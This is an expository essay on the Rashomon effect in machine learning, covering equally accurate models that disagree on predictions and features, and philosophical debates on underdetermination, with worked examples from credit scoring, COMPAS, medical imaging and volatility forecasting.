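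| Model | AUC | Outside estimate of risk | Credit inquiries in last six months | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (a sum of many small trees) | 0.789 | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine (a curved boundary) | 0.799 | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model (a combination of small scores) | 0.806 | 1% | 8% | 0% |

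The AUCs differ by less than 0.02, while each model's AUC varied by 0.02 to 0.03 across ten test samples. Yet the leading variable is the outside risk estimate in the boosted trees and the revolving credit burden in the logistic regression, and the additive model hardly uses the revolving credit burden. These figures describe the fitted models, so a variable with a figure near zero may still carry information about default that the model gets from another variable.

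### Where the ties come from

Parikh distinguishes three types of ties between equally accurate models: statistical ties, which more data will break; structural ties, which are built into the problem; and procedural ties.

The statistical causes are small samples and noisy outcomes. If the gap between two models' true losses is ten times smaller, telling them apart takes about a hundred times as many cases. Rudin and colleagues summarise an argument that noise also acts indirectly. Noise makes complex models more likely to fit accidents of the sample, so analysts choose simpler function classes, which tend to contain a larger share of good models. Part of the effect of noise therefore comes from the analyst's decision.

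Parikh concludes that statistical multiplicity vanishes with unlimited data. This is true of the models that a sample can't distinguish, but not of the Rashomon set as defined above, because its tolerance stays fixed. With unlimited data, $R(\varepsilon)$ converges to the set of all models whose true loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and there are usually many. If somebody measured every student in the world, cut-offs of 64 and 64.1 inches would probably still have accuracies within one percentage point of each other. The set narrows to one model only if a single model is best and the analyst lowers $\varepsilon$ as the data grow.

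Many models can be equally accurate because a neural network's loss, as a function of its weights, can have many separate low points of about the same depth. More data of the same kind may not remove them. Unobserved variables can also leave the data consistent with more than one explanation. Suppose half of a very large group of patients took a drug, and 60% of them recovered, compared with 40% of those who didn't. If nobody recorded how sick the patients were, the difference could be due to the drug, to sicker patients avoiding it, or to both.

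If everyone had taken the drug, the half who actually took it would have contributed 30 percentage points to the overall recovery rate and the other half between 0 and 50, giving a rate between 30% and 80%. By the same reasoning, the rate would have been between 20% and 70% if nobody had taken it. The drug's average effect could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points, and doubling the number of patients would not narrow that range. Parikh credits bounds of this kind to Manski's 1990 work and treats them as Rashomon sets with a tolerance of zero.

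However, many causal explanations can fit the data even when there is only one best classifier. Every effect in the range is compatible with the same recovery rates, 60% and 40%, so all the explanations make the same prediction for the next patient who chooses whether to take the drug. A researcher could therefore know the best classifier exactly and still not know whether the drug works.

Procedural causes come from how the analyst searches for a model. Training that starts from different random weights, stops early, or builds a tree one split at a time can return different models even when one model is best. Limiting the function class can also create ties if the class excludes the true relationship and leaves several approximations that are about equally poor. More data alone does not fix these problems, but a better search or a wider class might.

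### Redundant features

Parikh's sorting leaves out a simple case. Suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, as when a data set records the same measurement twice. For a linear model,

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=(w_1+w_2)\,x_1,$$

so only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. One model can put all its weight on $x_1$ and another can put all of it on $x_2$, and they will have exactly the same loss on any sample of any size. There is no hidden variable here. The squared-error loss is also convex, which means that it has no separate low points, only one valley with a flat floor. The tie is structural in the sense that more data of the same kind will never break it, but it comes from neither of the structural causes that Parikh discusses.

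Parikh's opening example is similar to this one, with two predictors that have a correlation of about 0.99. Because the predictors differ slightly, the squared-error loss has a single best pair of weights, and an analyst with a large enough sample would find it. The problem is therefore statistical, but it would be structural if the correlation were 1. An analyst with a few hundred cases may see little difference between the two. The tie between rules A and B in the two-cue example is also hard to classify as statistical or structural, since it exists under the zero-one loss and disappears under the log loss.

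An analyst can break the exact tie by penalising the squares of the weights, which makes the best model give $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal weight. Penalising the absolute sizes of the weights instead leaves the tie in place as long as both weights have the same sign. The equal split comes entirely from the penalty, because the data could break the tie only if they included cases in which the two features differed. It therefore seems better to add redundancy to the list as a separate structural cause. Redundancy is not rare, because many of the features that people measure on patients, defendants or borrowers overlap heavily.

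### Different parameters, same function

Two equally accurate models may differ only in their parameters, or they may make different predictions for some individuals, behave differently on new kinds of data, or use different features to reach the same prediction. These differences have different consequences, but a count of the models in a Rashomon set doesn't distinguish between them.

Neural networks are the clearest example of the first kind. An analyst can swap two neurons in the same layer, with their connections, and the network will give the same output for every input. A layer of ten neurons has $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ such orderings. In networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the analyst can also double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out without changing any output. A difference in weights alone is therefore not evidence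 that two networks use different features. Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set over functions so that these networks don't count as different models, though they sometimes work with parameters because the computation is easier.

### Different predictions for the same people

Rules A and B score the same and disagree about 42% of cases. Marx and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity, and they measure it in two ways. Start with a baseline model $h_0$, usually the most accurate one. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one model in the Rashomon set disagrees with the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with it:

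$$\alpha_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in R(\varepsilon)}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)],\qquad
\delta_\varepsilon=\max_{h\in R(\varepsilon)}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity counts the people whose prediction depends on the choice of model. Discrepancy counts how many predictions could change if one other model replaced the baseline, so it cannot exceed ambiguity.

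Their worked example has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, 25 for each combination, and the label is positive exactly when the features differ. No linear rule can get all four groups right, but four linear rules get three right, and each fails on a different group. Any two rules disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. For every case, some rule disagrees with the baseline, so ambiguity is 100%. A two-level decision tree would classify every case correctly, so the tie comes from the limited function class, and collecting more cases would not help.

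To measure ambiguity on real data, the researchers found, for each person, the most accurate linear classifier that gives that person the opposite of the baseline prediction, then checked whether its error was within the tolerance. On COMPAS data for 5,380 people, the baseline for predicting rearrest had an error rate of 32.7% on the training data and 33.4% on the test data. Allowing one extra percentage point of training error gave an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. Across eight data sets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%.

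These figures describe the extremes that the data permit. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions with various penalties, as an analyst might, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. These smaller figures are probably closer to what happens when two analysts use similar software. The baseline's accuracy limits discrepancy to $2L(h_0)+\varepsilon$, or about 66% here, so even 17% is far below the limit.

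This arbitrariness can affect some groups more than others. For predictions of violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, which used models that output probabilities, found a different pattern for rearrest, with 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. The most affected group evidently depends on the outcome, the models and the measure.

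A newer study, Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), found much less disagreement. Using data on about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, they trained scoring systems that add up whole-number points, and collected 78 with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. The points for each feature varied substantially between systems, but two systems picked at random agreed, on average, on 91% of the 1,881 people in the test data, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

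Singh and Castillo also calculated the lowest average agreement possible for a set of models with a given average error. For 78 models that are wrong 30% of the time on average, this minimum is about 57%. The observed agreement was much higher, which means the models mostly made mistakes about the same people. The disagreements were concentrated among people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

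The contrast with COMPAS has two likely causes. First, Singh and Castillo required that worse indicators never lower a person's score, and they searched for systems with similar error rates across groups, so fewer models qualified. Second, their search did not cover the whole Rashomon set. It started from ten models, and the solver stopped before proving that it had found the best ones. The 1,100 logistic regressions on COMPAS show how much an incomplete search can understate disagreement, so the Catalan result is good evidence about these 78 systems but weaker evidence about all equally good systems.

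Random choices made in training are enough to make neural networks give different predictions. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of five data sets. They varied only the initial weights in some pools, only the order of the training data in others, and only the dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) in the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the networks averaged about 86% accuracy with a standard deviation of less than one point, but ambiguity reached about 50%.

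Ambiguity counts a photograph if any one network in the set classifies it differently, so it tends to rise as the set gets larger. This is how it can reach about half the photographs, even though two networks that are each 86% accurate can differ on at most 28%.

The size of a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much its models disagree. On the three data sets that were not photographs, varying the networks' initial weights usually produced the smallest sets and the highest ambiguity. This spread the networks' accuracies more widely, so fewer came within the tolerance, but those that did were less alike.

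### Different behaviour on new kinds of data

Models can also agree on nearly all the available cases but perform differently when conditions change. Suppose that in the two-cue example, cue 1 still matches the label 70% of the time at a second hospital, but cue 2 matches it only half the time, no better than chance. Rule A still scores 70%, but rule B falls to 50% and rule C to 60%. Tests at the first hospital could not have shown which rule would stay accurate at the second.

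D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, made this problem widely known. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same score on held-out data from the training distribution. If those models behave differently on data from other distributions, a good score doesn't ensure that the procedure has returned one that behaves as users need.

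They contrast this with failures in which the best model for the training data is bound to be wrong for the intended use. In one reported case, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information that the rest of the image lacked, in which case the most accurate model for those images had to use them. In the two-cue example, the same kind of failure would occur if cue 2 matched the label 80% of the time at the first hospital. Rule B would then be the best rule, and every successful training run would find it and fail in the same way at the second hospital. When the cues tie at 70%, different runs can return different rules, and only some of those rules fail.

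D'Amour and colleagues trained a model repeatedly, changing only something that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. They checked that the resulting models did equally well on ordinary test data, then gave them three types of stress test. The first compared performance across subgroups. The second used data that differed from the training data in a known way, such as images with added noise. The third made specific changes to individual inputs that should not affect the output, and checked whether they did. If all the models did worse by the same amount, that would point to a fault in the data or the task, whereas drops of different sizes would show that the ordinary test had missed real differences between the models.

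They applied this protocol to production-grade deep learning systems in four areas: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In all four, the models' stress-test results varied with the seed. Three simpler examples, one of them with real genomic data, showed the same sensitivity to arbitrary choices. This is strong evidence that held-out accuracy did not determine important behaviour in those systems. It does not show that every pair of equally accurate models will behave differently, because each stress test covers only the changes its designers thought of.

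Parikh cites these experiments as evidence of both structural and procedural multiplicity. Both descriptions fit, because the training data leave several models equally good and the seed determines which of them a particular run returns. D'Amour and colleagues attribute the problem to training data with too few examples in which the intended features and the shortcuts lead to different answers. This shortage also explains why redundant features predict equally well and why a larger sample from the same source is unlikely to help.

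### Different features behind the same prediction

Two models can make the same prediction about a case for different reasons, as rules A and B do whenever the two cues agree. Neither accuracy nor ambiguity measures this difference, although it is the one that matters most for identifying the mechanism.

Apicella and colleagues compared pairs of networks that assigned the same class to the same input. They used four attribution methods, which score each feature for its part in a prediction, and measured how many top-scoring features the two networks shared. The overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, especially outside the image data. Attribution scores are indirect evidence, because different methods can give different scores for the same network. But the pattern was similar across all four methods, so it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. Parikh describes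 work in which researchers deliberately trained accurate image classifiers to use different concepts. One could recognise a tiger from its stripes, another from concepts related to hunting, and another from the surrounding jungle.

The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, can have a similar effect. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much large American companies' share prices would fluctuate the next day. The task is to predict a number rather than a class, but the same problem of equal scores arises. The researchers combined four network designs with three optimizers, trained each combination 13 times and tested the trained networks on 564,795 observations. In 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations, the difference in average error was not statistically significant.

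Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two errors are equal, so the researchers also tested for equality within stated margins. The normalised errors were mostly between 0.57 and 0.59. With a margin of 0.005, 31 of the 66 pairs counted as equivalent, and with a margin of 0.01, 45 did. A traditional linear model with hand-picked averages of past volatility had a lower average error than any of the network combinations.

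To separate the effect of the optimizer from random variation, Cortesi and colleagues then trained networks from the same initial weights, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than rerunning the same optimizer with new random choices. The predictions of networks that differed only in their optimizer were 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error apart, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

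The networks also relied on different parts of the past. Among LSTM networks, which process a series one step at a time, those trained with the optimizer Adam relied mostly on recent days, while those trained with a newer optimizer, Muon, also gave considerable weight to a range of earlier days. An analyst who used one of these networks to estimate how long a market shock lasts could get an answer that depended on the optimizer, even though the networks had the same design and similar forecast errors.

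## The underdetermination argument and its objections

You could not have told from the forecast errors alone which of those share-price networks relied on recent days and which also used earlier ones. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence does not settle which of several rival hypotheses to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a shopping bill. If you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, you can't have bought six oranges. But you might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and you can't work out which from the total. Similarly, an accuracy score can rule out some mechanisms and still be consistent with several others.

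### The argument and its Bayesian form

For classifiers, the argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence is a score: a model got a certain number of test cases right.
2. Models that rely on different features predict that score equally well.
3. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if the two give it different probabilities.
4. So the score does not favour any of these hypotheses about the model's features over the others.

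Bayes' theorem puts this in numbers. Let $E$ be the score, $H_A$ the hypothesis that the model is rule A from the two-cue example, which answers with cue 1, and $H_B$ the hypothesis that it is rule B, which answers with cue 2. Then

$$\frac{P(H_A\mid E)}{P(H_B\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_A)}{P(E\mid H_B)}\times\frac{P(H_A)}{P(H_B)}.$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, how much more probable $H_A$ was than $H_B$ before anyone saw the score. The fraction in the middle is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the two gives the odds afterwards. Suppose the model got 70 of 100 test cases right. Rule A has about an 8.7% chance of getting exactly that score, and so does rule B. The likelihood ratio is 1, so anyone who thought $H_A$ four times as probable as $H_B$ should still think so.

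The same score can nearly rule out guessing, even though it leaves the odds between rules A and B unchanged. A coin-tossing rule would get exactly 70 right about once in 43,000 tries, so the likelihood ratio favoring rule A over guessing is about 3,700.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems.

### Scores that favour one feature

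Premise 2 is true of rules A and B by construction, but not of features in general. The hypothesis "the model relies on cue 1" doesn't specify an accuracy, because both good and bad models can rely on that cue. To find the probability of a score under this hypothesis, a researcher has to average over all models that rely on cue 1, and the result may differ from the one for cue 2.

Some skin-lesion networks relied on doctors' ink marks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all networks that rely on ink reach 90% accuracy, but only one in ten of those that rely on the lesion do. A score of 90% is then five times as probable if a network relies on ink. Someone who initially thought the network was five times as likely to rely on the lesion as on ink should now think the two equally likely. This is why a surprisingly high score is a good reason to look for a leak or a shortcut.

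Near-ties also weaken the premise. If one rule has a true accuracy of 70% and another 69%, a typical run of 100 test cases gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02 in favour of the rule in use. With 10,000 cases, the ratio is about 10. A large test can therefore distinguish two rules with slightly different accuracies, but it will rarely show which of two features is being used, because some other model usually relies on the disfavoured feature and matches the score more closely.

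Researchers therefore have to establish premise 2 empirically in each case, by producing models that rely on different features but score the same.

### Duhem, Quine and two kinds of underdetermination

The classic source is "Physical Theory and Experiment", a chapter of the French physicist Pierre Duhem's book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. Duhem argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation. One of his examples is Otto Wiener's attempt to refute Franz Neumann's proposition that the vibration in polarised light is parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener deduced from it that a certain arrangement of light beams should produce dark and bright bands, and no such bands appeared. But the deduction also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration determines the brightness. Henri Poincaré pointed out that one could keep Neumann's proposition by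 assuming that brightness depends on potential energy instead. The experiment showed that either Neumann's proposition or another assumption behind the prediction was false, but not which.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge in 1951. He pictured our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, so that we can keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this holist underdetermination. Scientists face it when a prediction fails and they have to decide what to give up. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and postulated another planet, and they found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach to explain Mercury's orbit, but the planet they postulated, Vulcan, doesn't exist.

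Contrastive underdetermination is a different problem, in which the same evidence supports more than one theory. Duhem described it too, using Léon Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory predicted and the particle theory did not. Even if this finding had refuted the particle theory for good, Duhem wrote, it would not have proved the wave theory, because a physicist "is never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions". James Clerk Maxwell later showed that light could equally be a periodic electrical disturbance. John Stuart Mill had similarly argued in *A System of Logic* that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account for all known phenomena, and that there are probably a thousand more that our minds are not equipped to conceive.

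The classifier case is an example of contrastive underdetermination, because the model has succeeded and the question is which of several accounts of its success is right. Holist underdetermination arises when a researcher tests one of those accounts and the prediction fails. Suppose a researcher thinks a model relies on cue 1 and predicts that it will be equally accurate at a second hospital, where only cue 2 seems to differ. If accuracy falls, the researcher may have been wrong about the cue, or the second hospital may measure cue 1 differently.

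### Temporary and permanent ties

Some theories fit the evidence equally well only until better evidence is available. Duhem gives an example in his account of Kepler and Newton. Kepler's laws put each planet on an exact ellipse. Under Newton's theory, the planets also attract one another, which pulls them slightly off their ellipses, so the two theories contradict each other. Tycho Brahe, whose observations Kepler used, could not detect such small differences, but later astronomers with better instruments could.

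Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) contains the best-known example of theories that no observation could distinguish. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Van Fraassen calls such theories empirically equivalent. According to his constructive empiricism, science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable, and scientists can use a theory without believing its claims about what can't be observed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the same attitude to tools for studying neural networks. Researchers can use these tools for prediction and control without claiming to have found the network's "real" concepts. A hospital could likewise use rule A to classify patients without taking a view on why cue 1 works.

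Whether a classifier tie is permanent depends on which evidence researchers may use. If they may use only scores on cases from the same population, the tie between rules A and B is permanent. If they may choose the inputs, they can break it by checking the model's output on a single case where cue 1 is 1 and cue 2 is 0. No choice of inputs can separate two programs that give the same output for every possible input, though reading the code may distinguish them at once. Ties about the process in the population can be the hardest to break, since the necessary intervention may be impossible or unethical.

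Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, argues that full empirical equivalence is a stronger requirement than philosophers had recognised, because two fully equivalent theories must share many claims that are clearly theoretical. Similarly, two classifiers that give the same output for every combination of features, including combinations that never occur naturally, must rely on the same features. They can differ only in how they compute the output.

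### The demand for real rivals

Many philosophers doubt that underdetermination is a serious problem for science, because its defenders have produced few convincing rivals to actual theories. Quine could find no good examples, as *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021) recounts, and in 1975 he called it an open question whether our best overall theory of the world has any such rivals. Philip Kitcher replied that defenders should first "give us a rival explanation", and then we can consider how serious it is.

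Some defenders have tried to construct a rival to any theory. André Kukla's rival to a theory $T$ is the hypothesis that $T$ is false but everything observable happens as if it were true. The philosopher Kyle Stanford answers that this is a version of Descartes's deceiving demon, which threatens every belief equally and so poses no special problem for science. One can construct similar rivals for classifiers, such as a rule that follows cue 1 on every case anyone has tested and cue 2 on all the others, but they give no reason to doubt anything in particular.

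The biggest difference between the two debates is that the argument about classifiers doesn't need such tricks. Researchers have produced real rivals in enormous numbers, including about a trillion for a decision tree on the COMPAS data.

Not all of the trillion possible trees are reasonable, however. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan complains that writers on the subject draw dramatic conclusions from weak versions of the thesis. He argues that they treat every response to the evidence that logic permits as if it were also rational. A doctor might well reject most of the trees at a glance. Laudan's objection therefore reduces the number of rival models, but it still leaves more than one. A sensible analyst might have used either the boosted trees or the logistic regression on the FICO loan data, and those two models relied mainly on different variables.

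Stanford instead argues for underdetermination from the history of science. Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to today's. Each time, he argues, the evidence that people took to support the older theory also supported its successor, which nobody had yet thought of. If this has happened in nearly every field, our present theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of. He admits that this record is only fallible evidence, and several philosophers have criticised the inference.

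For a small function class, a computer can list every rival model in the class, so none of those remains unconceived. But the list leaves out models of other forms and, most importantly, models that use a feature nobody recorded. A confound nobody has thought of is exactly what Stanford means by an unconceived alternative.

### Evidence that a score discards

Laudan and Leplin's *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), the most influential reply to the underdetermination thesis, begins with three claims that most philosophers accept. Improvements in instruments change what counts as observable. Scientists usually need auxiliary assumptions to derive a prediction from a theory. Researchers add and drop these assumptions over time. The set of a theory's observable consequences is therefore never final, so a judgement that two theories are empirically equivalent is "both contextual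 and defeasible".

They test this on van Fraassen's example by imagining that physicists come to believe in a new particle, the "bason", which appears only when there is absolute motion. A laboratory could then measure the speed of the universe by counting basons, and theories that had seemed permanently equivalent would make different predictions. An opponent could make the theories equivalent again by adding that absolute motion produces antibasons, which destroy basons at once. But the opponent would then have to add the observed number of basons as a separate assumption, while the rival theory explains it.

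This is an objection to premise 1 of the classifier argument. The evidence is only a score because someone kept the total and discarded the individual results. Rules A and B have the same accuracy but give different answers in 42% of cases. If a researcher records the two cues and the model's answer for ten cases, the chance that no case separates A from B is $0.58^{10}$, or about 0.4%. Ruling out rule C, which tosses a coin when the cues differ, takes slightly more cases. Each time the cues differ and the model follows cue 1, the odds of A against C double, so ten such cases multiply them by 1,024.

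This is a good objection, and the model's individual answers are worth using when they are available, but they have limits. If two features always take the same value, no natural case will separate them. If they differ in one case in a thousand, a test set of 100 will contain no such case about 90% of the time. The researcher also needs to have recorded the feature that matters. Finally, the answers show only how the model behaves, not whether cue 1 causes the label.

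The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general reply from defenders of underdetermination. Even if every particular tie is temporary, there may always be some rival that the evidence has not yet excluded, and it need not be the same rival each time. This is plausible for classifiers with many overlapping features, but false when there are only two cues and sixteen possible rules, because enough answers will exclude all but one rule.

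Laudan and Leplin also deny that theories with the same consequences must have the same support, because a hypothesis can gain support from evidence it doesn't imply. Singh (2022) describes one of their two examples in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, a set of seminar slides on their paper. The theory of continental drift implies that every region once had a different climate, and also that the magnetism in old rocks points in a different direction from the magnetism in newer ones. Finding the magnetic pattern supports the theory, and through it the claim about climate, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism.

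The other example is the hypothesis that regular reading of scripture brings on puberty in boys. It implies that boys who read scripture from the age of seven will have reached puberty by sixteen. This prediction is correct, but it is no evidence for the hypothesis, because the boys would have reached puberty by then anyway. The observation is almost equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Laudan and Leplin used the example against their opponents, but it illustrates premise 3 well.

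In Bayesian terms, support of the continental-drift kind changes the prior odds. Two accounts of a classifier may predict its score equally well, yet other knowledge may make one much more plausible. The argument's conclusion survives because it is only about the score. Laudan and Leplin refute the stronger claim that no evidence could ever favour one account over the other. John Earman complained in 1993 that nobody can judge how serious underdetermination is without specifying the methods of inference, which Laudan and Leplin don't do. The Bayesian form of the argument at least makes its method explicit.

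### Would success be a miracle?

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. Someone might similarly argue that a classifier couldn't be right 95% of the time unless it had identified the mechanism. *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data*, by William Newton-Smith and Steven Lukes, describes a more cautious realism, in which all our theories may be false but later ones contain more truth than earlier ones.

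The miracle argument in effect contradicts premise 2, because it requires a high score to be very improbable for a model that relies on the wrong things. Sometimes it is, but even then the conclusion doesn't follow without the prior odds. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate models rely on the disease process, and all 10 reach 90% accuracy. Only 5% of the other 990, or about 50 models, also reach 90%, so the requirement is met. Yet only about one in six of the models that reach 90% relies on the disease process.

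Selection can also explain the success. Van Fraassen replied to the miracle argument that we should not be surprised if current theories predict well, since scientists discard the ones that don't. That is debatable as a history of science, but classifiers are made this way, by a training procedure that keeps a rule with low error and discards the others. A good score on separate test data rules out mere memorising, but the classifier may still rely on a shortcut that works throughout the same population.

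Physics has also made successful predictions from a theory that wasn't strictly true. Astronomers located Neptune by calculating from Newton's laws, which general relativity has since replaced. A realist can say that Newton's theory was approximately true, and for planets it was. It's much less clear how a model that relies on ink marks could be approximately true, because its mechanism isn't close to that of a model that relies on lesions, even if their scores are close.

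The miracle argument is more persuasive when a model succeeds under conditions that its training did not cover. If a classifier trained at one hospital keeps its accuracy at ten others, with different equipment and different habits of marking lesions, that would be a strange coincidence if it relied on ink. The likelihood ratio is no longer 1, because the rival models predict different results. However, this evidence consists of more than a single accuracy score.

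### Prior knowledge

If two accounts predict the score equally well, researchers may still be able to choose between them using what they already know. A dermatologist knows that ink doesn't cause cancer, and a neuroscientist may know that a brain area responds to effort. Such knowledge can set prior odds far from even, and a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged.

Using priors to choose between the models is reasonable as long as everybody remembers that the conclusion came from the priors. Suppose one analyst puts the odds at nine to one for cue 1, and another at nine to one for cue 2. After a million test cases, both will report 70% accuracy and disagree exactly as much as before, because the likelihood ratio is 1. Bayesians often defend priors on the grounds that shared evidence eventually brings people to agree, and that defense doesn't apply here.

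Prior knowledge can also be about the wrong process. The dermatologist's knowledge that ink doesn't cause cancer is excellent evidence about the disease, but it is no evidence that the network ignores ink. A network trained on images with ink marks may use the ink to classify them.

Philosophers have a longer list of tie-breakers, which they call theoretical virtues, such as simplicity, scope and fit with other theories. In *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, Carrier finds ties useful because scientists' choices between accounts that the evidence supports equally reveal which non-empirical values they hold. In the short book *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, Dana Tulodziecki argues that the virtues can help to resolve actual cases in scientific practice.

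### Simplicity

Simplicity is the virtue that machine learning has studied most. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), argue that when many models are about equally good, some of them are probably simple. In outline:

1. Take a complicated function class, such as polynomials of high degree, and suppose its Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole "ball": some function and everything within a distance $\delta$ of it.
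2. Suppose also that a simpler class approximates the complicated one well, so that every complicated function has a simple one within $\delta$.
3. Then the function at the centre of the ball has a simple neighbour, which lies inside the ball and therefore inside the Rashomon set. It is almost as accurate as the best complicated model.

If several separate balls fit into the set, there are at least as many simple models in it.

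Each condition can fail. The Rashomon set may be too small to contain a ball, or the simple class may be too crude to come close. Rudin adds that the argument suits noisy problems, where the features leave the outcome partly to chance. It is less likely to apply to recognising objects in photographs, where the image determines the label and very complex networks do best. Researchers can also inspect the Rashomon set only for the sample, not for the whole population. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect check that takes little computation. If several different learning methods score about the same without overfitting, the set may be large and a search for a simple model worthwhile.

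Rudin came to this view through practical work. Starting in 2007, she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using records that included dispatchers' typed notes and data on cables going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could understand the simpler models, and their comments helped her team correct the data, which eventually improved accuracy.

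This is a strong argument for preferring a simple model for making decisions, but it does not show that the simple model is true, and Semenova and colleagues did not claim that it does. In the 2019 version of the paper, they wrote that the goal in machine learning is "not necessarily to find out the truth", but to predict well on new data. Rudin now recommends studying causes without relying on any single model.

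There are good reasons not to infer the mechanism from a model's simplicity. A larger Rashomon set may contain a larger number of simple models, and these need not agree with one another. Rules A and B, for example, are equally simple but rely on different cues. A preference for fewer features would exclude rule C, but if a disease produces both symptoms, an account that mentions only one of them is simpler and incomplete.

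Simplicity also depends on how the analyst describes the cases. Suppose a data set records cue 1 and whether the two cues agree, which gives the same information as recording cue 1 and cue 2. Rule A still needs one feature, but Rule B now needs both, since it has to give cue 1's answer when the cues agree and the opposite answer when they don't. An analyst who prefers simple rules would therefore choose A, but would choose B if the data recorded cue 2 and whether the cues agree.

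Kepler's laws are a counterexample to the idea that the simpler of two models that fit the data equally well must be true. An exact ellipse is simpler than an orbit disturbed by every other planet, and it fitted Brahe's observations to about the limit of their precision. But the planets do disturb one another, so their orbits are not exact ellipses. Simplicity is evidence of truth only if there are independent reasons to expect a simple process, for example when a disease is already known to run in families in the pattern a single gene would produce.

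### Restricting the function class in advance

Every learning method makes assumptions, whether or not the analyst states them. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) notes that for any conceivable prediction, infinitely many models fit all the earlier data and also make that prediction. What a neural network predicts therefore depends on its architecture as well as its data.

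The related no-free-lunch theorems show that if every way of labelling the unseen cases is equally probable, all learning algorithms have the same expected performance on them. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes that many standard algorithms should be understood as needing a model class as well as data. Mathematical guarantees justify these algorithms only relative to that class. So an analyst who restricts the class is changing an assumption the algorithm already needed, not adding one to a neutral procedure.

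Restricting the class of rules can break a tie. In the two-cue example, if the class contains only rules that ignore cue 2, rule A alone has the best score, which is still 70%. But the analyst learns nothing about cue 2 by excluding it, so the restriction helps to identify a mechanism only if separate evidence supports the restriction.

*Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains why even a justified restriction on the function class may not be enough to identify the mechanism. A classifier predicts an outcome $Y$ from $X$, the measurements scientists can make of the variables $S$ in the real mechanism. Restricting the function class can reduce the number of models that predict $Y$ well, but it can't close the gap between $X$ and $S$, which arises before the classifier receives any data. For example, if a fever reading is a poor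 proxy for an infection, it is still a poor proxy when only one good model remains.

The most ambitious recent restriction is in language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that must pass much of its computation through concepts people can understand. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with them, and inserted a layer of concepts just before the part of the network that scores each possible next token. Each score is the sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder, so a user can see exactly how much each concept added and can strengthen or suppress it.

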